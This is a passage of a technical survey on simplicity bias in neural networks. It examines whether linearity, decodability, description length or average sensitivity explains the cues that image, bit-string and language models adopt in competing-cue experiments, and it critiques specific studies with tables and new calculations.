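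Bank size is a good variable to change because the digits, the colours, the watermark's position and its number of pixels stay the same, and the cue remains perfectly predictive. But the cue's description has to grow with bank size in any language, by the same counting argument as for random signed majorities. There are about 2<sup>196</sup> ways to divide 200 patterns into two equal banks, so with probability above 99.9%, no program shorter than about 186 bits gets a random division right, a guarantee that experiments setting colour against shape don't offer.

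### What else the bank size changes

The number of patterns also affects how linear the watermark is and how soon a network can learn it. The table covers the range Marty and colleagues used, from 1 to 100 patterns per bank. The chances and image counts are new calculations and apply only to working out the environment from the watermark.

| Patterns per bank | Bits to assign the patterns to banks | Chance that one pixel tells the banks apart | Chance that a threshold rule does | Average number of images until every pattern has appeared |
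|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 64% | 100% | 15 |
| 16 | 29 | about 0% | nearly 100% | 130 |
| 33 | 63 | about 0% | about 50% | 315 |
| 100 | 196 | about 0% | about 0% | 1,176 |

With up to about three patterns per bank, there is usually a pixel that is on in every pattern of one bank and off in every pattern of the other, so the network only has to read that pixel. A weighted sum of the 32 pixels can almost always separate banks of up to 16 patterns each, but almost never banks of far more than 33. As the banks grow, the task changes from reading one pixel to computing a weighted sum and then to using a lookup table. Linearity falls, average sensitivity presumably rises from its minimum of 1, and a probe needs more examples.

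An experimenter could reduce this problem by using only banks of five to 16 patterns. One pixel is then rarely enough, a threshold rule almost always is, and the number of bits needed to assign the patterns rises from 8 to 29 as the bank grows. The XOR with colour would still make the complete cue nonlinear, but equally so at every bank size. This range would hold linearity fixed, but not decodability.

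The last column is harder to interpret. A network can't learn which bank a random pattern belongs to until it has seen that pattern, whatever its biases. Suppose a learner with no bias toward short descriptions memorises every watermark it sees, guesses on the rest, and uses whichever cue is more accurate on new images. With 200 patterns in all, it would switch from an 85% accurate digit cue to the watermark after about 240 images, and with 20 patterns after about 24. A delay that grows with the bank is therefore expected even without a simplicity bias, so only the size of the delay could support the theory.

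### Code length or learning speed

The size of the delay is hard to interpret too, because the prequential code is a measure of learning speed (see the section on description length). Marty and colleagues still go further than the earlier image studies, since they predict a number of examples and not just a ranking. But a rival theory could use the same learning curves without description length. Under that theory, a network uses whichever cue it has learned to predict with better at a given amount of data.

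Learning speed and description length predict that a network will switch cues at different times. Suppose the network guesses until it has seen 100 examples of the digit cue and then gets 85% right, while for the watermark cue it guesses until 1,000 examples and then gets everything right. Learning speed alone predicts a switch at 1,000 examples, when the watermark becomes the better predictor. The code for the digit takes 39 bits plus 0.61 bits per example, and the code for the watermark takes 1,000 bits, so description length predicts a switch at (1,000 − 39)/0.61, or about 1,580 examples.

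If the watermark took ten times as long to learn, both predictions would rise about tenfold. They would be almost perfectly correlated across settings, so a correlation of 0.976 with one would do little to rule out the other. Comparing how far the observations fall from each prediction could still distinguish the two, provided the noise in the estimates is smaller than the factor of 1.6 between the predictions. Marty and colleagues already have the learning curves needed for this comparison.

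It would also help to measure the code length in a different architecture from the one whose choice it predicts. Marty and colleagues used a single small network, because each point on a learning curve requires training a new one. Another improvement would be to stop flipping labels, so that the digit and the watermark cue both match every label. Changing the amount of data would then no longer trade accuracy against complexity. The theory predicts that networks choose the cue with the shorter code, so they should use the watermark when the bank is small and the digit when it is large. The experimenter could look for the bank size at which the choice switches. A preference for quickly learned cues would also produce a switch, so this version would still need a cue pair matched on learning time.

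In the table below, "varied" marks the measure that the experiment manipulated or used to rank the cues. "Held fixed" means the cues have about the same value on that measure, and "confounded" means they also differ on it, usually in the same direction. Most of the "confounded" entries are judgements based on how each experimenter built the cues, since few of the studies calculated more than one measure.

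| Experiment | Explanation credited | Linearity | Decodability | Description length | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scimeca and colleagues, colour to orientation | description length | confounded | confounded | varied | confounded |
| Hermann and Lampinen, colour, shape and texture | decodability | confounded | varied | confounded | confounded |
| Shah and colleagues, slabs | number of linear pieces | varied | confounded | confounded | confounded |
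| Shah and colleagues, digit and vehicle | number of linear pieces | varied | confounded | confounded | confounded |
| Yunis, digit and vehicle | low rank of the weights | confounded | confounded | confounded | confounded |
| Hermann and colleagues, rescaled numbers | availability | held fixed | varied | held fixed | confounded (slope) |
| Hermann and colleagues, size of objects | availability | confounded | varied | held fixed | confounded |
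| Marty and colleagues, bank size | description length | confounded, except within 5 to 16 patterns | confounded | varied | confounded |

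## How close experiments on bit strings and text come

With bit strings, an experimenter can calculate linearity, description length and sensitivity exactly instead of estimating them from how an image looks. Few studies use this to separate the measures, because most were designed to compare architectures or to support one measure. The main exception is a 2026 experiment in which transformers could learn either of two rules with nearly equal accuracy. In text, where exact calculation is rarely possible, researchers have mostly studied decodability.

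### Transformers and LSTMs on random labels

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* trained transformers and LSTMs on data with no rule to find. Each dataset held 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels, and the networks trained until they made no errors on it. How a network labels new strings then depends on its own biases. Across 15 datasets, with 100 trained models for each, the transformers consistently ended with lower average sensitivity than the LSTMs. Both kinds of network started with insensitive functions and became more sensitive as they trained.

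The study credits average sensitivity, but its measurements don't cleanly separate it from other measures of simplicity. For networks with random weights on seven-bit strings, it also calculated the size of the smallest Boolean expression for each function, a kind of description length, and the "critical sample ratio", the share of inputs where flipping some single bit changes the output. Both correlated with average sensitivity. The critical sample ratio is 100% minus the share of zero-sensitivity inputs, so the study also can't show whether transformers lean toward low average sensitivity or toward the zero-sensitivity inputs that Kövér and colleagues later proved typical of long strings.

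The study uses Bayes' rule to connect random networks to trained ones. Suppose training worked by drawing random weights until a network fitted the data. Two cues A and B that fit equally well would then win in proportion to how often random weights compute them:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B).

The study cites evidence that ordinary training gives roughly the same probabilities. If so, an experimenter could predict the winner of a competing-cue experiment by sampling weights and counting, without training anything, but only for very small cues. Among 10 million random LSTMs on five-bit strings, about one in 30,000 computed the parity of all five bits, and none of 10 million random transformers did. For 25-bit cues, both counts would almost certainly be zero.

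A more useful result for separating the measures comes from two parities on 40-bit strings, which the networks learned separately:

| | Parity of all 40 bits | Parity of 4 of the 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | struggled to fit it | generalised |
| LSTMs | learned it easily | memorised the training data |
| Average sensitivity | 40 | 4 |
| Code within the family | 0 bits | 16.5 bits |

Average sensitivity and description length rank these cues in opposite orders. The transformers succeeded on the sparse parity, which is less sensitive, and the LSTMs succeeded on the full parity, which has the shorter description. An LSTM reads one bit at a time, so it can compute the full parity by storing a single bit, but for the sparse parity it must also track its position.

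That study did not make the two parities compete. It found that both architectures could learn both kinds of parity on strings of up to 20 bits, so an experiment that did make them compete would pass the control of learning each cue alone. For 20-bit strings, the sparse parity takes 12.2 bits to specify, few enough that another description language could reverse the ranking of the two parities. Comparing the architectures would still be informative, because if transformers chose the sparse parity and LSTMs the full one, no measure that assigns each cue a fixed value could predict both choices.

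According to the study, the bias toward low sensitivity does not directly explain why transformers generalise on sparse parities. The study also reports two results that went against its hypothesis. When strings varied in length, transformers and LSTMs did about equally well on similar sparse tasks. On two sets of film reviews labelled positive or negative, transformers did not end with lower sensitivity than LSTMs, measured by how often replacing a word changed the prediction.

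On real data, by contrast, Vasudeva and colleagues found transformers less sensitive than other networks, including LSTMs. The two studies may disagree because they used different tasks and measured sensitivity differently. Vasudeva and colleagues also linked lower sensitivity to flatter regions of the loss and to better robustness, and they intervened on sensitivity to make transformers more robust. None of these experiments compares cues, so a less sensitive network might also be following a more linear or more decodable cue. Comparing architectures also changes other properties of the network along with its sensitivity.

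### A trap made from noise

Peters and colleagues came closer by giving transformers data that two rules fitted almost equally well. They labelled random strings with a target function, flipped some of the bits without changing the labels, and gave the transformers only the noisy strings and their labels.

The best guess for a noisy string is not always the target's value on that string. It is the more probable label, given all the clean strings that the noisy one could have come from. This averaging smooths out detail, so the best guess usually has a lower average sensitivity than the target. For random functions of many bits, Peters and colleagues show that average sensitivity falls from n/2 to about

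(n/π) × arccos(2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)),

where p is the chance that a bit flips. At p = 20%, that is 0.34n.

Peters and colleagues first looked for a correlation by training transformers on 3,200 random functions, each of which depended on a few of ten bits. The networks did worse at recovering the target when the best guess was much less sensitive than the target. But when the gap in sensitivity was large, the best guess also tended to be much more accurate on the noisy data, so a network with no simplicity bias would have moved away from the target too. They acknowledge this confound.

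To remove it, they searched for a target whose best guess was hardly more accurate than the target itself. They considered only functions that depend on the number of ones, because there are just 2<sup>n+1</sup> on n bits. They chose one that depends on eight bits of a longer string and equals 1 when three or four of those bits are 1. The noise level was 20%. The percentages in this table are new calculations from that definition.

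| Ones in the noisy string | Share of strings | Chance that the label is 1 | Target | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 19% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 34% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 52% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 21.9% | 64% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 27.3% | 59% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 21.9% | 42% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 10.9% | 24% | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3.1% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 6% | 0 | 0 |

The trap is the best guess of the label from the noisy string, and it equals 1 when that string has two, three or four ones. It differs from the target only on strings with two ones, where the label is almost equally likely to be 0 or 1. On noisy data, the trap is right 62.4% of the time and the target 62.0%.

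As the section on cue pairs mentioned, transformers favoured the less sensitive rule until Peters and colleagues added a loss term that penalises low sensitivity. With that term, the large majority of transformer runs ended much closer to the target. (The abstract describes the term as penalising high-sensitivity solutions, but the formula and the main text show the opposite.)

This is stronger evidence than the correlation. The near match in accuracy largely rules out the explanation that transformers simply follow the more accurate rule. The added term changes the training objective but not the data or architecture, whereas comparing transformers with LSTMs changes many things at once. The switch also shows that transformers can learn the target from noisy data, so inability does not explain their earlier failure. Peters and colleagues had already kept only training settings with which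 at least 70% of networks learned a function from clean data, which is close to the control of learning each cue alone.

The match isn't perfect. Of the 10,000 training strings, about 1,090 have two ones, and on average 39 more of these have label 1 than label 0. That difference typically varies by about 33 between random samples, so most samples would slightly favour the trap. Peters and colleagues picked a sample on which the best possible lookup table did only about as well as the target, which should narrow the gap. They also kept each network's weights from the point in training where it was most accurate on noisy validation data, which also slightly favours the trap.

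A larger problem is that sensitivity is not the only measure on which the two rules differ.

| Measure | Target | Trap | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.63 | trap |
| Inputs with zero sensitivity | 18% | 37% | trap |
| Maximum sensitivity | 6 | 7 | target |
| Linearity | 85.5% to 91.8% | at least 96.5% | trap |
| Polynomial degree | 8 | 8 | tie |
| Code length as a range of counts | 5.5 bits | 5.5 bits | tie |

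The trap's sensitivity differs from the target's by only 25%, though Peters and colleagues describe it as much lower. The trap is also no shorter to describe than the target, because each rule is one of the 45 possible ranges of counts on eight bits, "three to four" or "two to four".

The trap is more linear than the target, however. The threshold rule "output 1 when at most four bits are 1" matches the trap on 96.5% of strings and the target on 85.5%. No threshold rule matches the target as well as this one matches the trap. As the section on cue pairs explained, a linear cue on eight bits has an average sensitivity of at most 2.19, and the target has 3.5. Changing a rule's output on one of the 256 strings changes its average sensitivity by at most 16/256, or 0.0625. A threshold rule must therefore differ from the target on at least 21 strings, so its accuracy is at most 91.8%.

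A transformer that preferred linear rules would therefore fall into the same trap. The added loss term does not separate sensitivity from linearity either. It rewards sensitivity, but any function with a sensitivity well above 2.19 must be some distance from every threshold rule, so the term also pushes the network away from linear rules. The experiment is good evidence against description length as the whole explanation, because a tie on that measure cannot explain why transformers prefer the trap. The remaining possible explanations are average sensitivity, linearity and decodability, which Peters and colleagues did not measure.

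Another function from the same study would make a cleaner trap. Peters and colleagues also trained networks to output 1 when at least two of four chosen bits are 1, with 32% noise. The best guess on the noisy data is "at least one of the four", which is 2.2 percentage points more accurate than the target. None of the networks came close to learning the target, whatever the strength of the added term. But with about 27.5% noise, the two rules are equally accurate. Both are threshold rules with a linearity of 100%, and their descriptions differ only in one number. The target has an average sensitivity of 1.5, and the "at least one" rule has 0.5. Rewarding sensitivity would no longer force the network away from linear rules. If transformers still preferred the "at least one" rule, linearity could not be the reason.

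This version confounds sensitivity with label balance. "At least one of the four" equals 1 on 94% of strings and the target equals 1 on 69%, so a general bias toward the more common label would look like a preference for low sensitivity. The experimenter would need another pair of rules in which the more sensitive rule is less balanced.

### Parities that change several measures together

Paren trained transformers and fully connected networks on data with several parity cues, in over 50,000 training runs. Each cue is the parity of half the bits in its own block, and Paren uses block length as a proxy for availability. The last three columns here are new calculations.

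| Block length | Bits in the parity | Average sensitivity | Code length | Best threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 bits | 75% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 8.0 bits | 68.8% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 17.5 bits | 62.3% |

Because half of every block counts, a longer block makes the cue more complex on all three measures, and presumably harder to decode from an untrained network. If a network prefers the cue with the shorter block, any of the four measures can explain it. The design is an example of the correlation that Paren expects among definitions of simplicity (see the first section), although parities are very artificial cues.

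Dropping that rule would separate description length from average sensitivity. Choosing which three of ten bits belong to a parity takes 6.9 bits, and so does choosing seven, because that is the same as choosing the three to leave out. The average sensitivities of the two parities, however, are 3 and 7. If a network strongly preferred the parity of three bits, description length in this code could not explain it. Linearity would still rank the two parities in the same order as sensitivity, at 75% against 65.6%, so this pair would leave two measures confounded instead of three.

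In one set of runs in Paren, one of the two cues was uninformative, so the networks were in effect learning a four-bit parity hidden in 14, 16, 18 or 20 bits. Average sensitivity stayed at 4, while the code length rose from 10.0 to 12.2 bits. Paren reports that the extra irrelevant bits usually made little difference, except when data were scarce. Going from eight relevant bits out of 16 to nine out of 18 adds only 1.9 bits to the code length, but with 8,000 examples it cut the transformer's accuracy from nearly perfect to 75.7%. This suggests that the number of relevant bits matters more than the code length. The evidence is weak because the four-bit parity may have been easy for the networks at every input length, while the nine-bit one was near their limit.

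When Paren put cues in competition, the cues usually differed in how well they predicted the label. One experiment paired an eight-bit cue that matched the label 85% of the time with a second cue whose length and predictivity varied. With at least 80,000 training examples, both the fully connected network and the transformer learned to use the more predictive cue in every case. With fewer examples, the fully connected network was typically slightly better at learning the second cue when it was predictive but long, and the transformer was slightly better at falling back on the 85% cue when the second was unreliable.

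Another experiment had one perfectly predictive cue and five weak ones, each right 60% of the time. A vote among the five would be right 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both architectures had trouble using the strong cue once its block reached ten bits, but when the weak cues had two-bit blocks, the trouble started only at 14 bits. A cue on a two-bit block is the value of one bit, the simplest cue on every measure. These weak cues did the least harm, although they should have done the most if simpler cues were better at drawing networks away from the strong one.

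One possible explanation, unrelated to simplicity, is that longer blocks make the training examples easier to memorise. Five two-bit blocks contain ten random bits and five six-bit blocks contain 30, and more random bits make it easier for the network to tell examples apart. To vary only the rivals' simplicity, an experimenter would fill the unused positions with random bits, but Paren fills them with a constant.

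Paren reports accuracy on test data, not a choice score on conflict inputs. In the two-cue experiment, Paren arranged the cues so that whenever the more predictive one was wrong, the other was wrong too. High accuracy therefore shows that a network used the more predictive cue, but low accuracy doesn't show whether it used the less predictive cue, a mixture of the two or memorized examples.

### Text and the readability of cues

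Experiments on text usually start with a language model that has already trained on a large body of writing. This training makes some properties of a sentence easy to read from the model's activations before an experimenter fine-tunes it (trains it further) on a particular task. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why fine-tuned models often rely on superficial cues when probes can decode better ones from the same activations. They hypothesized that two quantities predict which cue the model uses: how easily a probe can extract each cue before fine-tuning, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give about which cue is right.

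The design needs three kinds of example. The target cue always determines the label, and the spurious cue usually accompanies it.

| Example | Target cue | Spurious cue | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | present | present | 1 |
| neither | absent | absent | 0 |
| spurious only | absent | present | 0 |

Only the third kind shows the model that the spurious cue is unreliable. If these examples make up 5% of the data, the spurious cue has a predictivity of 95%. Without them, the two cues are equally predictive, as in the experiments on simplicity.

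*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) measures extractability as Lovering and colleagues do, using the code length that Voita and Titov proposed. For the target cue, the probe learns to distinguish examples with both cues from examples with only the spurious cue, so the spurious cue is always present and cannot help. For the spurious cue, the probe learns to distinguish examples with only the spurious cue from examples with neither, so the target cue is always absent. This is a good way to keep each cue from affecting the other's score, and a competing-cue experiment on bit strings could copy it.

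The 2023 study fine-tuned models with rewards instead of labels and found a bias toward the more extractable cue. In its six sentiment tasks, the spurious cue's code length was between 0.19 and 5.64 times the target's, so the spurious cue had the shorter code in some tasks and the longer code in others. This makes the tasks much more informative than a set in which the spurious cue is always easier. The probes were noisy, with ratios varying by roughly 5% to 20% across five seeds. The study could calculate code lengths only for the smaller of its two models, GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

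Both studies support decodability as a predictor of the model's choice, and they measure it before the cues compete, which avoids the circularity discussed in the first section. But code length measures how quickly a small classifier learns a cue from the model's activations, and fine-tuning also trains a classifier on those activations. The result is therefore close to saying that a model relies on the cue it would learn faster if trained on each cue separately. The studies also don't hold the other measures fixed. Some spurious cues in the 2023 study, such as the number of spaces in a text or a particular symbol at its start, probably have short descriptions too, whatever their sensitivity.

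How easily a cue can be extracted after training is a poor guide to whether a model relies on it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) applied the same code-length measure to two well-known shortcuts in tasks where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another: the sentences share many words, or one of them contains a negation. Methods designed to stop models from relying on such shortcuts made the shortcuts easier to read from the activations, so a model can use a cue less even as the cue becomes easier to extract.

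Another design keeps the cues fixed and varies the amount of pretraining. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words and compared them with the standard version, pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on ambiguous tasks, in which a linguistic cue, such as the form of the main verb, and a surface cue, such as the position of a particular word, both predicted the label. The models learned to represent the linguistic cues after fairly little pretraining, but needed far more before they preferred those cues to the surface ones.

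This is the closest experiment on text to the pretraining manipulation in cue pairs 2 and 3. The sentences, the cues' descriptions and the cues' sensitivity to changes in the words are the same for every model, so none of these can explain why the preference changed. Decodability can, but only if it is measured more finely than by whether a probe succeeds, because probes could decode the linguistic cues well before models preferred them. Code length might show the difference. Pretraining also changes much more than the readability of two cues, and Warstadt and colleagues had no control model pretrained on the same amount of unrelated text.

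Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2021), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, used description length to detect a preference instead of predicting one. They trained sequence-to-sequence networks on a handful of ambiguous examples. For instance, a string of *a*s paired with a string of *b*s of the same length fits both counting and always writing the same output. They then measured how many bits each network needed to encode further examples labelled by each candidate rule. The network leans toward the rule with the shorter code. This shows partial preferences that a choice score would miss, for example when a network rarely follows either rule exactly.

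Because the network has already trained on the ambiguous examples, this code length is a result of the competition and can't explain its outcome. The preferences depended on the architecture. LSTMs and transformers favoured a rule based on hierarchical structure over one based on linear position, and convolutional networks favoured the linear rule. Architecture also mattered for the two parities on 40 bits, where transformers and LSTMs differed. A description length that doesn't depend on the network can't account for either result.

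The table uses the same terms as the one for image experiments. "Opposed" means that the measure ranks the cues in the opposite order to the measure the experimenters varied. As before, most entries are judgements based on how each experiment worked.

| Experiment | Explanation credited | Linearity | Decodability | Description length | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, random labels | average sensitivity | confounded | confounded | confounded | varied |
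| The same study, full and sparse parity learned separately | architecture | confounded | confounded | opposed | varied |
| Vasudeva and colleagues, networks compared | sensitivity to changed tokens | confounded | confounded | confounded | varied |
| Peters and colleagues, target and trap | average sensitivity | confounded | not measured | held fixed | varied |
| Paren, length of the parity block | availability | confounded | confounded | confounded | confounded |
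| Lovering and colleagues, target and spurious cue | extractability | confounded | varied | confounded | confounded |
| *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* | extractability | confounded | varied | confounded | confounded |
| Warstadt and colleagues, amount of pretraining | pretraining | held fixed | varied | held fixed | held fixed |
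| Kharitonov and Chaabouni, ambiguous sequences | architecture | confounded | confounded | used to measure the choice | confounded |
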